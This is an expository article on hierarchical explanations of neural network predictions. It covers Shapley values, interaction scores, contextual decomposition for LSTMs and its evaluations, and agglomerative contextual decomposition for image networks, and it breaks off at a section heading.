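# Hierarchical explanations of neural network predictions

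## Why scores for single words hide how they combine

A hierarchical explanation of a neural network's prediction starts with single parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, and combines them into larger and larger nested groups. It gives every group a score for its effect on the prediction. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, introduced the idea with the phrase "not very good". To interpret the phrase correctly, a network has to treat "good" as praise, "very good" as stronger praise and the whole phrase as criticism. Separate scores for each word cannot show these changes, and most earlier explanations consisted only of such scores.

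Explanations of this kind are local, meaning that each one covers a single prediction and not how the network behaves on other inputs. They are also post hoc, meaning that they are computed after the network has been trained. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) count composition, such as negation or the merging of meanings from different parts of a sentence, among the things that nobody clearly understood about how language networks work.

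The quantity being explained is usually a logit, the raw number that a classifier's final layer computes for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations use logits because they have no upper limit. When a probability is already 0.999, one more favourable word barely changes it, but the logit can still rise by as much as before.

### Scoring one feature at a time

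A feature is one unit of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a small image region. An attribution is a number for how much a feature contributed to the prediction. To compute one, a method needs a way to represent the feature's absence. Most networks cannot run with part of their input missing, so the method replaces the feature with a neutral value called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for vision networks and a word vector of zeros for text. The zero vector corresponds to no actual word, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions the empty string as another option for sentiment classifiers.

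Changing the baseline can change each variable's score. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each variable gets a score of ½, but with (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both results are valid because each compares (1, 1) with a different baseline.

Occlusion, the simplest method in common use, replaces a feature with the baseline, runs the network again, and scores the feature by the drop in output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports how a classifier's output changed as a grey square moved across an image. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did the equivalent with text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), erasing one word at a time and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

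Integrated gradients works by gradual change. It starts at the baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates how steeply the output F responds to each feature on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The method uses gradients along the path because the gradient at the input can be zero if the output has levelled off there, even for a feature that had a large effect on the output earlier on the path.

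The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Put the features in some order, add them to the baseline one by one, and credit each with the change it causes on arrival. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are d features, then

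φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ values of v. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which people sample some of the orders instead.

Unlike occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. The two methods can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

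Both are additive attributions, in which the score of a phrase is the sum of the scores of its words. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) groups six existing methods into one additive class and uses results from game theory to show that, under certain conditions, Shapley values are the only solution in that class. This is a strong argument for using Shapley values to score single words, but it has no bearing on whether such scores are enough.

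### "Not very good", worked through

In an invented example, someone runs a sentiment model on every subset of the three words, replacing any missing words with the baseline, and records the logit for each subset. A positive logit means a favourable review.

| Words present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −1 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, good | −2 |
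| not, very, good | −1 |

Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to each word in turn, compares the bottom row with the three rows for pairs. Without "not" the score would be 3, so "not" gets −1 − 3 = −4. "Very" gets −1 − (−2) = +1, and "good" gets −1 − (−1) = 0. "Good" gets zero even though it is the only word that carries an opinion, because once "not" is there, this model is equally negative with or without "good". The three scores also add up to −3, although the output is −1. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar oddity for "not interesting", where occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the text becomes less negative when the word is removed.

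For the Shapley values there are six orders to average.

| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "very" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good, very | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| very, good, not | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | +1 | +2 |
| good, very, not | −4 | +1 | +2 |
| Average | −2.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley values for "not" (−2.5), "very" (0.5) and "good" (1) sum to −1, and their signs look sensible. But the values for "very" and "good" add up to only 1.5, although the model scores "very good" 3 on its own. The 1.5 averages over cases with and without "not", and the reader cannot separate the two. A model that added these three values wherever the words occur would have the same Shapley values, so the reader cannot tell from the scores whether a model handles negation or only adds a fixed number for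 each word.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify but do not endorse the assumption behind word-by-word heat maps: that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption is hard to defend for text that contains negation.

### What the words do together

The missing quantity is the interaction, the part of a group's effect that its parts do not produce separately. For two features i and j it is

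v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set, the input with every feature replaced. "Very" and "good" have an interaction of 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = +1, the strengthening. "Not" and "good" have −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3, the reversal. "Not" and "very" have −1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 0.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses the general version, which takes the value for the whole group, subtracts the values for every subset one member smaller, adds back those for subsets two members smaller, and so on with alternating signs. For all three words this gives −1 − (−1) − 3 − (−2) + (−1) + 0 + 2 − 0 = 0, so the three words have no interaction beyond those between pairs.

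The pieces now add up to the prediction of −1. The words alone contribute −1, 0 and 2, and the interactions contribute +1 and −3. The pieces also explain the Shapley values, because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. The value for "good" is 2 plus half of +1 and half of −3, which gives 1. This division spreads the reversal across two words' scores, so neither score shows it.

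Dhamdhere and colleagues expect negation in a sentiment network to appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and they write that if no such interaction is detectable "the network needs fixing". Errors collected by Li and colleagues suggest that such interactions often matter. They ranked words by how much erasing them helped the network reach the correct label. Two words that ranked high were "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and "enjoying" in a sentence where the reviewer thinks he should be enjoying the film but evidently isn't. In both cases, the surrounding words reverse what the word usually implies. Erasing one word shows that it pushed the network toward the wrong label, but not which neighbouring word the network failed to take into account.

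One remedy would be to list the interactions between words, and a family of methods does this. But the lists grow quickly, since twenty words have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the reader still has to work out how the interactions together produce the sentence's final score.

### A tree as a compromise

A set of n features has 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one, so a sentence of twenty words has 1,048,576. Only 210 of these are unbroken runs of words, but that is still too many to read for one prediction. A tree that merges two neighbouring pieces at a time, from single words up to the full sentence, has 39 entries. Singh and colleagues defend this reduction by citing work in psychology and philosophy which suggests that people prefer explanations that are simple but informative.

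In the small example, the tree could join "very" (0) and "good" (2) into "very good" (3), then add "not" (−1) to reach −1. The first step shows "very" strengthening "good", and the second shows "not" reversing the phrase. This tree doesn't show scores for "not good" or "not very". Another tree could join "not" and "very" first (−1) and then add "good", again ending at −1. Its scores are also correct, but it doesn't show that the model scores "very good" as strongly positive.

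Every method of this kind therefore requires two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is how to score a group. Even with the full table, "very good" has several reasonable scores. Keeping only those two words gives 3, adding their Shapley values gives 1.5, and occluding both at once gives −1 − (−1) = 0, because "not" alone scores −1. Contextual decomposition, the 2018 method from which much of the later work descends, computes phrase scores from the network's internals instead of removing words.

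The other decision is which groups to display. An algorithm can build them up from single words, split the whole sentence into parts, or take them from a grammar. It can also fix them before computing any scores, as methods based on Owen values do for images. In practice, choosing the groups is fairly easy to separate from scoring them. Singh and colleagues note that their grouping procedure works with any function that scores groups of features. A misleading tree may therefore have sound scores for badly chosen groups, or bad scores for well-chosen groups, and an experiment that tests only the finished tree will often not show which.

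### Labels for every phrase

Testing any of this requires a collection of text in which phrases, as well as whole sentences, have known values, such as the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) ran a parser over excerpts from film reviews to split each sentence into a parse tree of nested grammatical phrases. The 11,855 sentences yielded 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. The phrases appeared in random order so that the surrounding sentence would not influence the rating.

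The ratings have the structure that a hierarchical explanation is meant to recover. Most short phrases are neutral, and stronger sentiment tends to build up in longer ones. Negating a compliment turns it into a criticism, but "not terrible" is only less bad than "terrible". Models also differ widely in how well they handle negation. On 21 positive sentences and their negations, a classifier that counts words and adjacent word pairs got the reversal right 19.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the network that Socher and colleagues proposed. That gap is large enough to leave open whether a given network has learned negation at all.

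SST gave researchers a convenient measure, the phrase correlation, of how closely a method's phrase scores track human ratings of the same phrases. The measure is limited because the raters saw phrases out of context, whereas a network processes "very good" within a sentence and may handle it differently there. Also, only phrases that the parser recognised have ratings. *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?* (2015) warns that conclusions about networks that process text as a plain sequence may have to be weaker on a dataset built from parse trees. A similar caution applies to explanations, because if a parse joins "very" to "good" first, "not very" is not a phrase and has no rating to compare with a method's score.

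### Faithful, plausible, consistent

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible if it matches what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation, and that human-provided labels have the same problem. If they are right, a high correlation between phrase scores and human ratings is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. For example, if a network ignores "not", a faithful method should show this, and its scores will correlate worse with the ratings as a result. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and people will always find a counterexample.

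Consistency is a looser word, and the literature uses it for at least four things:

- Consistency across levels means that a group's score follows from the scores of its parts together with their interaction.
- Consistency across contexts means that a phrase gets the same score whatever sentence it stands in, a property that Jin and colleagues call context independence.
- Consistency across methods means that different methods give similar scores or trees for the same prediction.
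- Consistency under small changes means that the explanation stays nearly the same when the input and the output do.

Attribution methods agree poorly even on single features. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods for scoring interactions also disagree in an example from *Faith-Shap* (2022), which applies four interaction indices to the same film review. Three of them rank the pair "headache" and "instead" at or near the top, with values between 0.25 and 0.33, but the rest of their rankings differ. The fourth ranks a pair of full stops first, with a value of −13.4.

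Stability under small changes is more closely linked to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common working assumption that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Under that assumption, an explanation that changes greatly between such inputs is unfaithful. But a stable explanation can still be unfaithful, since a method that gave every word a score of zero would be perfectly stable. Context independence can even make an explanation less faithful. If a network treats "very good" differently after "not" than after "the film was", a score that is the same in both places describes the phrase in general and misses how the network handled it in this prediction.

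## Scoring a phrase inside a network: contextual decomposition, 2018

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase without removing any words from the sentence, whereas every score for "very good" in the worked example came from running the model with some of the words removed. The method splits each intermediate result in the network into a part due to the chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) devised it in *Beyond Word Importance* for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), then a standard tool for processing text.

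### How an LSTM combines words

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. Between words it keeps two lists of numbers. The cell state c works as a memory, and the hidden state h feeds into the processing of the next word and, after the last word, into the prediction. At word number t, the two states become

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The candidate g is new material for the memory. The other three lists, f, i and o, are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters it, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. Each gate depends on the current word's vector xₜ and the previous hidden state. The input gate, for example, is

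iₜ = σ(W xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b)

where W and V are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned constant called the bias, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other gates have the same form with their own weights. The candidate does too, except that it uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Words interact through the products in these equations. When the network processes "good" in "not good", the hidden state already reflects "not". The hidden state feeds into both the input gate and the candidate, so the network can store "good" differently after "not" than after "very", or hardly store it at all.

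An earlier method, cell decomposition, unrolled the memory equation into a sum with one term per word (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017, *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*). Each term is what the word added, reduced by all the later forget gates. Murdoch and Szlam put the terms in reading order and scored each word by the change it made to the output. To check the scores, they built a classifier that looks only for phrases with consistently high ones. It labelled 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. On film reviews, one of the classifier's errors was to call a review positive because it contained "witty dialogue", although the reviewer found the film boring. The LSTM labelled that review correctly.

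Cell decomposition is additive on the logit scale, so a phrase's score always equals the sum of its words' scores. The word scores are also hard to interpret. The score for "good" in "not good" already reflects "not", because earlier words affect the gate and the candidate, and the method cannot separate the effects of the two words.

### Sharing out a curved function

Contextual decomposition makes this separation at every step. For a chosen phrase, it writes both states as sums:

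hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The β parts should contain what comes from the phrase alone. The γ parts contain the rest, including anything the phrase and its context produce jointly. All four parts start at zero, and the method updates them at every word of the sentence.

Each gate receives up to four pieces: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous hidden state, the context's part of it, and the bias. The gate adds the pieces and applies σ. Because σ is nonlinear, the effect of one piece depends on how large the others are, so the method needs a rule for dividing the result among them. Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearization, because it rewrites a nonlinear function as a sum of contributions.

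For two pieces y₁ and y₂ entering a tanh, the share of y₁ is

L(y₁) = ½ { [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)] }

The first bracket is the change in tanh when y₁ is added first, and the second is the change when y₁ is added after y₂. Swapping y₁ and y₂ gives the share of y₂. Since tanh(0) is 0, the two shares add up to tanh(y₁ + y₂). With four pieces, there are 24 orders to average over.

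This is the formula for a Shapley value, with the pieces as players and the function's output as the payoff. Murdoch and colleagues describe the rule as an approximation to Shapley values. The resemblance holds only for a single operation, because the method applies the rule repeatedly to pieces of internal sums and combines the results by other rules. The final score of a phrase is therefore not its Shapley value for the whole network.

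The arithmetic is easier to follow with a ReLU, a function common in image networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a ReLU unit without a bias receives 2 from the phrase and some other number from the context.

| Input from context | Change if phrase comes first | Change if phrase comes second | Phrase's share | Context's share | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
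| −3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On its own, the phrase would raise the output from 0 to 2. Added after a context of −3, it changes nothing, because 2 − 3 is still negative, so the average change is 1. Added after a context of −1, it raises the output by 1, so the average is 1.5.

The phrase's input is the same in all three rows, but its share ranges from 1 to 2. In the top row, it gets a share of 1 from a unit that outputs 0. The tanh in an LSTM behaves similarly. For the inputs in the first two rows, the phrase's shares are about 0.60 and 1.24, and the second is larger than any value tanh can produce. The context affects β through the averaging, so β is not strictly what the phrase contributes alone. Later researchers criticised this dependence on context. Singh and colleagues dropped the averaging rule for ReLUs when they extended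 the method to convolutional networks, because it worked poorly on deep image classifiers.

### Dividing the products

After linearization, the input gate and the candidate are both sums, so their product expands like (a + b)(c + d). When the network is processing a word of the phrase, that word's term counts as part of the phrase, so every term in either sum belongs to the phrase, the context or the bias. The expansion therefore has nine kinds of product, which the method assigns as follows.

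| | Candidate: phrase | Candidate: context | Candidate: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate: phrase** | β | γ | β |
| **Gate: context** | γ | γ | γ |
| **Gate: bias** | β | γ | γ |

Every product that involves the context goes to γ. So does the product of the two biases, which doesn't depend on the phrase. Multiplying the forget gate by the old memory gives six more products. Two of these go to β: the phrase's part of the old memory times the phrase's share of the gate, and the same part times the bias's share. In total, 5 of the 15 products go to β.

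Contextual decomposition treats each word outside the phrase as context. If the phrase is "very good" in "not very good", any effect of "not" on how the network stores "good" goes to γ. If the phrase is "not very good", that effect goes to β instead, so the score of the longer phrase can differ from the sum of its parts' scores.

Words after the phrase matter too, because a later word might close the forget gate and wipe the phrase from memory. β still keeps the shares that the phrase and the bias have in the gate, and the erasure appears in γ with the opposite sign. The phrase can therefore get a high score even though the final memory hardly contains it.

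Finally, the method adds up the β products to get the new βᶜ and the γ products to get the new γᶜ. It divides tanh(cₜ) into a β share and a γ share with the two-piece formula, then multiplies both by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues left that gate undivided because splitting it brought no improvement. The output gate depends on every word so far, so leaving it undivided gives the context another way to influence β.

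After the last word, the network's output matrix turns β into a score for each class. The scores from β and γ add up to the logits. This is a form of completeness, but it doesn't show that the split is good, because any other assignment of the fifteen products would also add up to the logits. When the two classes are positive and negative, Murdoch and colleagues subtract one class's score from the other's to get a single number.

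Each phrase needs its own pass through the network, so scoring all 210 unbroken runs of words in the twenty-word sentence would take 210 passes.

### Comparing word scores with a simpler model

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM to classify the film reviews in SST as positive or negative, with 87.2% accuracy, and another to classify Yelp reviews, with a 4.6% error rate. They compared contextual decomposition with leave-one-out, integrated gradients, cell decomposition, and gradient times input, which multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector.

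The first test concerned single words. Logistic regression gives each word one fixed coefficient, wherever the word occurs, and people generally trust these coefficients as a guide to which words matter. Murdoch and colleagues reasoned that good word scores from an LSTM should be somewhat related to these coefficients.

| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
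| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition ranked first on SST, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp, behind the older cell decomposition. The integrated gradients result depended on some improvised choices. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline, rescaled the scores within each review, and left out about 6% of the Yelp sample because numerical problems made the scores unusable.

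The comparison is also a weak test of faithfulness. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call it inadequate because a linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. A perfect correlation would be suspicious, since it would suggest the LSTM treats words much as the linear model does.

### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

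The next test used phrases whose parts have opposite sentiments. The motivating example was "used to be my favorite", a phrase from a Yelp review that is negative overall. "Favorite" is strongly positive on its own, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile, but the other four methods scored it as neutral or clearly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

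To test whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that contain a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. They selected both the phrases and the subphrases using a logistic regression model with coefficients for short word sequences, keeping only phrases with an absolute score above 1.5. The scores for positive and negative subphrases were clearly separated under contextual decomposition but had almost the same distribution under each of the other methods.

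Murdoch and colleagues ran a second search, on SST, for longer phrases. They selected reviews in which a phrase making up between one and two thirds of the text was judged by human raters to be opposite in sentiment to the whole review. One such review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and goes on to complain about the actress's choices. They measured how well the scores separated positive from negative phrases with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. A value of 1 means that the positive phrases all score higher than the negative ones, and 0 means that they show no tendency to score higher.

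| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. Contextual decomposition ranked first for both single words and phrases, but the other methods ranked very differently on the two, so how well a method scores words is evidently a poor guide to how well it scores phrases. Gradient times input had the lowest word correlation on SST but came second for phrases, and integrated gradients fell from second to fourth.

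Both searches rest on the assumption that a faithful score for "favorite" must be positive, but the LSTM might have learned that "favorite" after "used to be" signals a disappointed customer. The searches, like the phrase correlation, are therefore better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. They do show that contextual decomposition can give part of a sentence a score opposite to the network's prediction for the whole sentence, which the other methods often failed to do.

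### Extracting negation

Murdoch and colleagues used negation to examine interactions directly. They searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that combined a negating part with a part that had positive or negative sentiment. The negating part had to include "not", "never", "lacks" or one of eight similar words near its start. Some phrases turn praise into criticism, such as "isn't very interesting", and others do the reverse, such as "isn't a bad film".

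For each one they computed

interaction = score(whole phrase) − score(negating part) − score(negated part)

If the numbers in the earlier invented example were contextual decomposition scores, "not very good" would have an interaction of −1 − (−1) − 3 = −3. Additive methods always give an interaction of 0, so leave-one-out is the only one of the other four methods that could be included in a comparison of interactions.

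The subtraction works because of how the method assigns products that involve both "not" and "very good". These products go to γ when either part is the chosen phrase, and to β when the chosen phrase is "not very good". The subtraction therefore leaves mostly the joint effect of the two parts, along with some changes in the averaged shares.

With contextual decomposition, the interactions for the two kinds of negation formed clearly separate distributions. Both lay towards the extremes of the distribution for all phrases under five words, so negation was among the strongest interactions the method found. With leave-one-out, the two distributions overlapped around zero, so it missed many negations. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that their LSTM had learned a negation mechanism.

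That conclusion is plausible for an LSTM with 87.2% accuracy. This is a better test than the word correlations because it measures what single-word scores leave out. But it relies on human labels to determine whether each negation should make the sentiment more positive or more negative. It also compares whole distributions, so it cannot confirm the score of any particular phrase.

The method can also show how a network represents negation, because β is a list of numbers until the output matrix converts it into a score. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these lists for words and two-part interactions and looked for the nearest neighbours of each. Those of "not bad" included "never dull", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny". They present these matches only as anecdotal evidence.

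### A test with a known answer

All of these tests came from the method's inventors. In his dissertation, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) calls validation a recurring challenge and says that each new method he developed needed a new evaluation scheme. Arras and colleagues instead chose a task simple enough for the right scores to be known in advance.

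The test used LSTMs with a single hidden unit, trained on sequences of numbers in which only two numbers mattered. Fifty networks learned to add the two, and another 50 learned to subtract the second from the first. The networks made almost no errors, so a faithful score for each number should rise as the number rises, or fall as the number rises if the network subtracts it.

On addition, the scores from contextual decomposition had correlations of 99.997% with both numbers. On subtraction, the correlations should have been close to +100% for the first number and −100% for the second, but they averaged −25.9% and −50.0% and varied widely from one network to the next. Gradient times input did much better, with 97.9% and −98.8%. Occlusion had a correlation of 99.0% for the first number but only −69.0% for the second.

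An LSTM has to keep track of order to subtract but not to add, and it uses its gates for that. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates saturate, with values stuck near 0 or 1, and that linearization is inaccurate there. This is a serious result for contextual decomposition, which depends on the gates to reveal interactions. A one-unit network doing arithmetic is very different from a sentiment classifier, but Arras and colleagues regard the task as a minimum requirement for any trustworthy method.

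Arras and colleagues also tested word scores on SST, using an LSTM that sorts reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each sentence that the network had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the loss of accuracy. On a scale where random removal is 0 and occlusion based on probabilities is 100, contextual decomposition reached 92 and gradient times input 66. Contextual decomposition did less well at finding words that had pushed the network towards a wrong answer. It reached only 36 on the same scale when they removed the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences.

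The method can find the words that support a prediction, but it can fail badly where order matters. The reason for using it is its phrase scores, which neither experiment tested.

### Other ways to make the split

How to assign products to β and γ is a choice, and other researchers have made it differently. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backwards through a network, has a version for LSTMs that gives all the credit to the signal passing through a gate and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, justify this on the ground that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. When a signal from the phrase passes through a gate opened by the context, this rule credits the phrase, whereas contextual decomposition assigns the product to γ.

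In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) let users choose how interactions between phrase and context are assigned. They studied how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". The subject determines the verb's form, but the words in between help determine when the network should use that information. The 2018 rule leaves such joint effects out of the subject's score, so Jumelet and colleagues added to β the products of a gate value from the context and the phrase information it acts on.

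Jumelet and colleagues then varied how they treated the biases. For sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun, the subject's score favoured the correct verb 90.3% of the time when it included products with the biases, and 60.5% when it did not. The biases alone favoured the singular verb 98.8% of the time. For sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, the subject's score favoured the correct verb every time under both rules. They conclude that the network treats the singular as its default and needs evidence from the subject to choose the plural. They could discover this only by comparing several splits. A user who sees the scores from just one split would not know how much those scores depend on the rule.

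The scores also depend on which orders are averaged. Murdoch and colleagues always put the bias first because this gave better results. Jumelet and colleagues object that this inflates the bias's share, because the share no longer depends on the size of the other pieces. They tested simple sentences with a singular subject, leaving out products involving the biases. The subject's score favoured the correct verb 69.7% of the time when they averaged over all orders, and 7.7% when the bias always came first.

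All these variants need access to the network's weights and intermediate values, so they cannot explain a model that returns only its predictions. They also need rules for every type of layer. The 2018 rules cover only LSTMs, but researchers have since written rules for convolutional networks and transformers. Contextual decomposition also scores only the phrases a user chooses, so it does not find the few phrases in a sentence that are worth showing.

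## Building a tree from the bottom up, 2018 to 2019

In agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), an algorithm rather than the user chooses the phrases. It starts from single words or pixels and repeatedly enlarges the groups that look most important, until they cover the whole input. Singh and colleagues released ACD in 2018 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. They describe it as the first method to explain single predictions with a hierarchy. To make it work on images as well as text, they first extended the scoring rules beyond LSTMs.

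### Scoring rules for image networks

Besides ReLUs, convolutional networks, then the usual choice for images, have convolutional layers and max-pooling layers. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small areas of the previous layer and adds a bias to each. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small area. As in an LSTM, β is the part of each layer's output due to the chosen group and γ is the rest, so the two must add up to that output.

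A weighted sum is easy to split, because the weights W can multiply β and γ separately. The bias b belongs to neither part, so ACD divides it in proportion to their sizes:

β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

At a max-pooling layer, ACD finds the position with the largest total value and copies β and γ from there. At a ReLU, the group gets what it would have produced alone, and γ gets the remainder:

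β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Suppose a unit with a bias of 1 receives 2 from the chosen phrase or patch and −3 from the context. The group supplies 2 of the total absolute input of 5, so it receives 0.4 of the bias. The group's part, β, is then 2.4, and the context's part, γ, is −2.4. They sum to 0, so the unit outputs 0, but the ReLU rule still gives the group a score of 2.4. The averaging rule from 2018 would have given it 1.2.

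| Input from context | Group's share of the bias | β after the ReLU | γ after the ReLU | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.40 | 2.40 | −2.40 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| +1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

The context still affects β in this unit, but only through how the bias is divided, a dependence that Jin and colleagues later criticised. In a full network, the context also helps determine which position each max-pooling layer selects.

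A group that lowers a unit's output does not get a negative score for it. If the group contributes −2, the context contributes 3 and there is no bias, β becomes 0 and γ becomes 1, although the unit would have output 3 without the group. The suppression shows up only when the two parts are merged, since their combined score is 1 and their separate scores are 0 and 3.

In a network without biases or max-pooling, β would be exactly the output for the chosen group with every other feature set to zero. Singh and colleagues call that simpler score "build-up". When they compared the two on VGG-16, a deep image classifier, the results were similar in the early layers but diverged in the later ones. ACD's image scores are therefore closer to the network's output with the context removed than the word "decomposition" suggests.

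Singh and colleagues reached these rules by trial and error, after a direct extension of the 2018 rules performed badly on deep networks. Dividing the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that should not influence the prediction. They judged both improvements by looking at heat maps of example photographs. Choosing rules this way favours explanations that look plausible, because someone has to decide beforehand which areas should matter. The changes had little effect on the smaller networks they used for film reviews and handwritten digits.

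Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019) published software that often works unchanged on common image networks but may need extra code for unusual layers. Yu, Odisho and Carroll (2024) extended contextual decomposition to transformers.

### Growing the groups

Scoring one group takes about as long as running the network once, so scoring every possible group is out of the question for an image. ACD searches for promising groups instead:

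1. Score every single feature and place it in a priority queue, a list that keeps the highest-scoring entries at the front.
2. Take the top-scoring groups from the queue and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring feature, which means a word on either side of a phrase or a pixel next to a patch.
4. Score each extended group, subtract the score of the group it grew from, and place it in the queue with the difference as its priority.
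5. Go back to step 2.

For sentiment classification, the search ends once it has selected every word. For images, it ends after a preset number of rounds, and ACD then merges the remaining patches one by one using the same criterion. On large photographs, Singh and colleagues saved time by starting from 14-by-14 superpixels, which are small blocks of pixels. They also filled in any pixels that a patch surrounded.

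A setting called k, fixed at 95 for images and 90 for text, controls how many groups each round selects. The paper describes these as the groups "within k%" of the highest score, which could include almost every group at such high values. Singh's code for this step, which INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020) reuses, instead treats k as a percentile and keeps the groups whose scores reach it. With k at 90, it would select the top two of twenty words with different scores. Selecting several groups at once lets separate phrases or patches grow side by side and merge later.

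When a group covers the whole input, γ is zero, so the score at the top of the tree is the network's output.

The search is greedy: it takes the step that looks best at each point and never goes back. It can add a group to the tree only by extending one of the group's parts. A phrase like "used to be", whose words mean little separately, may therefore not enter the tree until a group that began with stronger words nearby expands to include it. Two distant words that affect each other can't be in the same group until that group includes everything between them.

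### What the joining score subtracts

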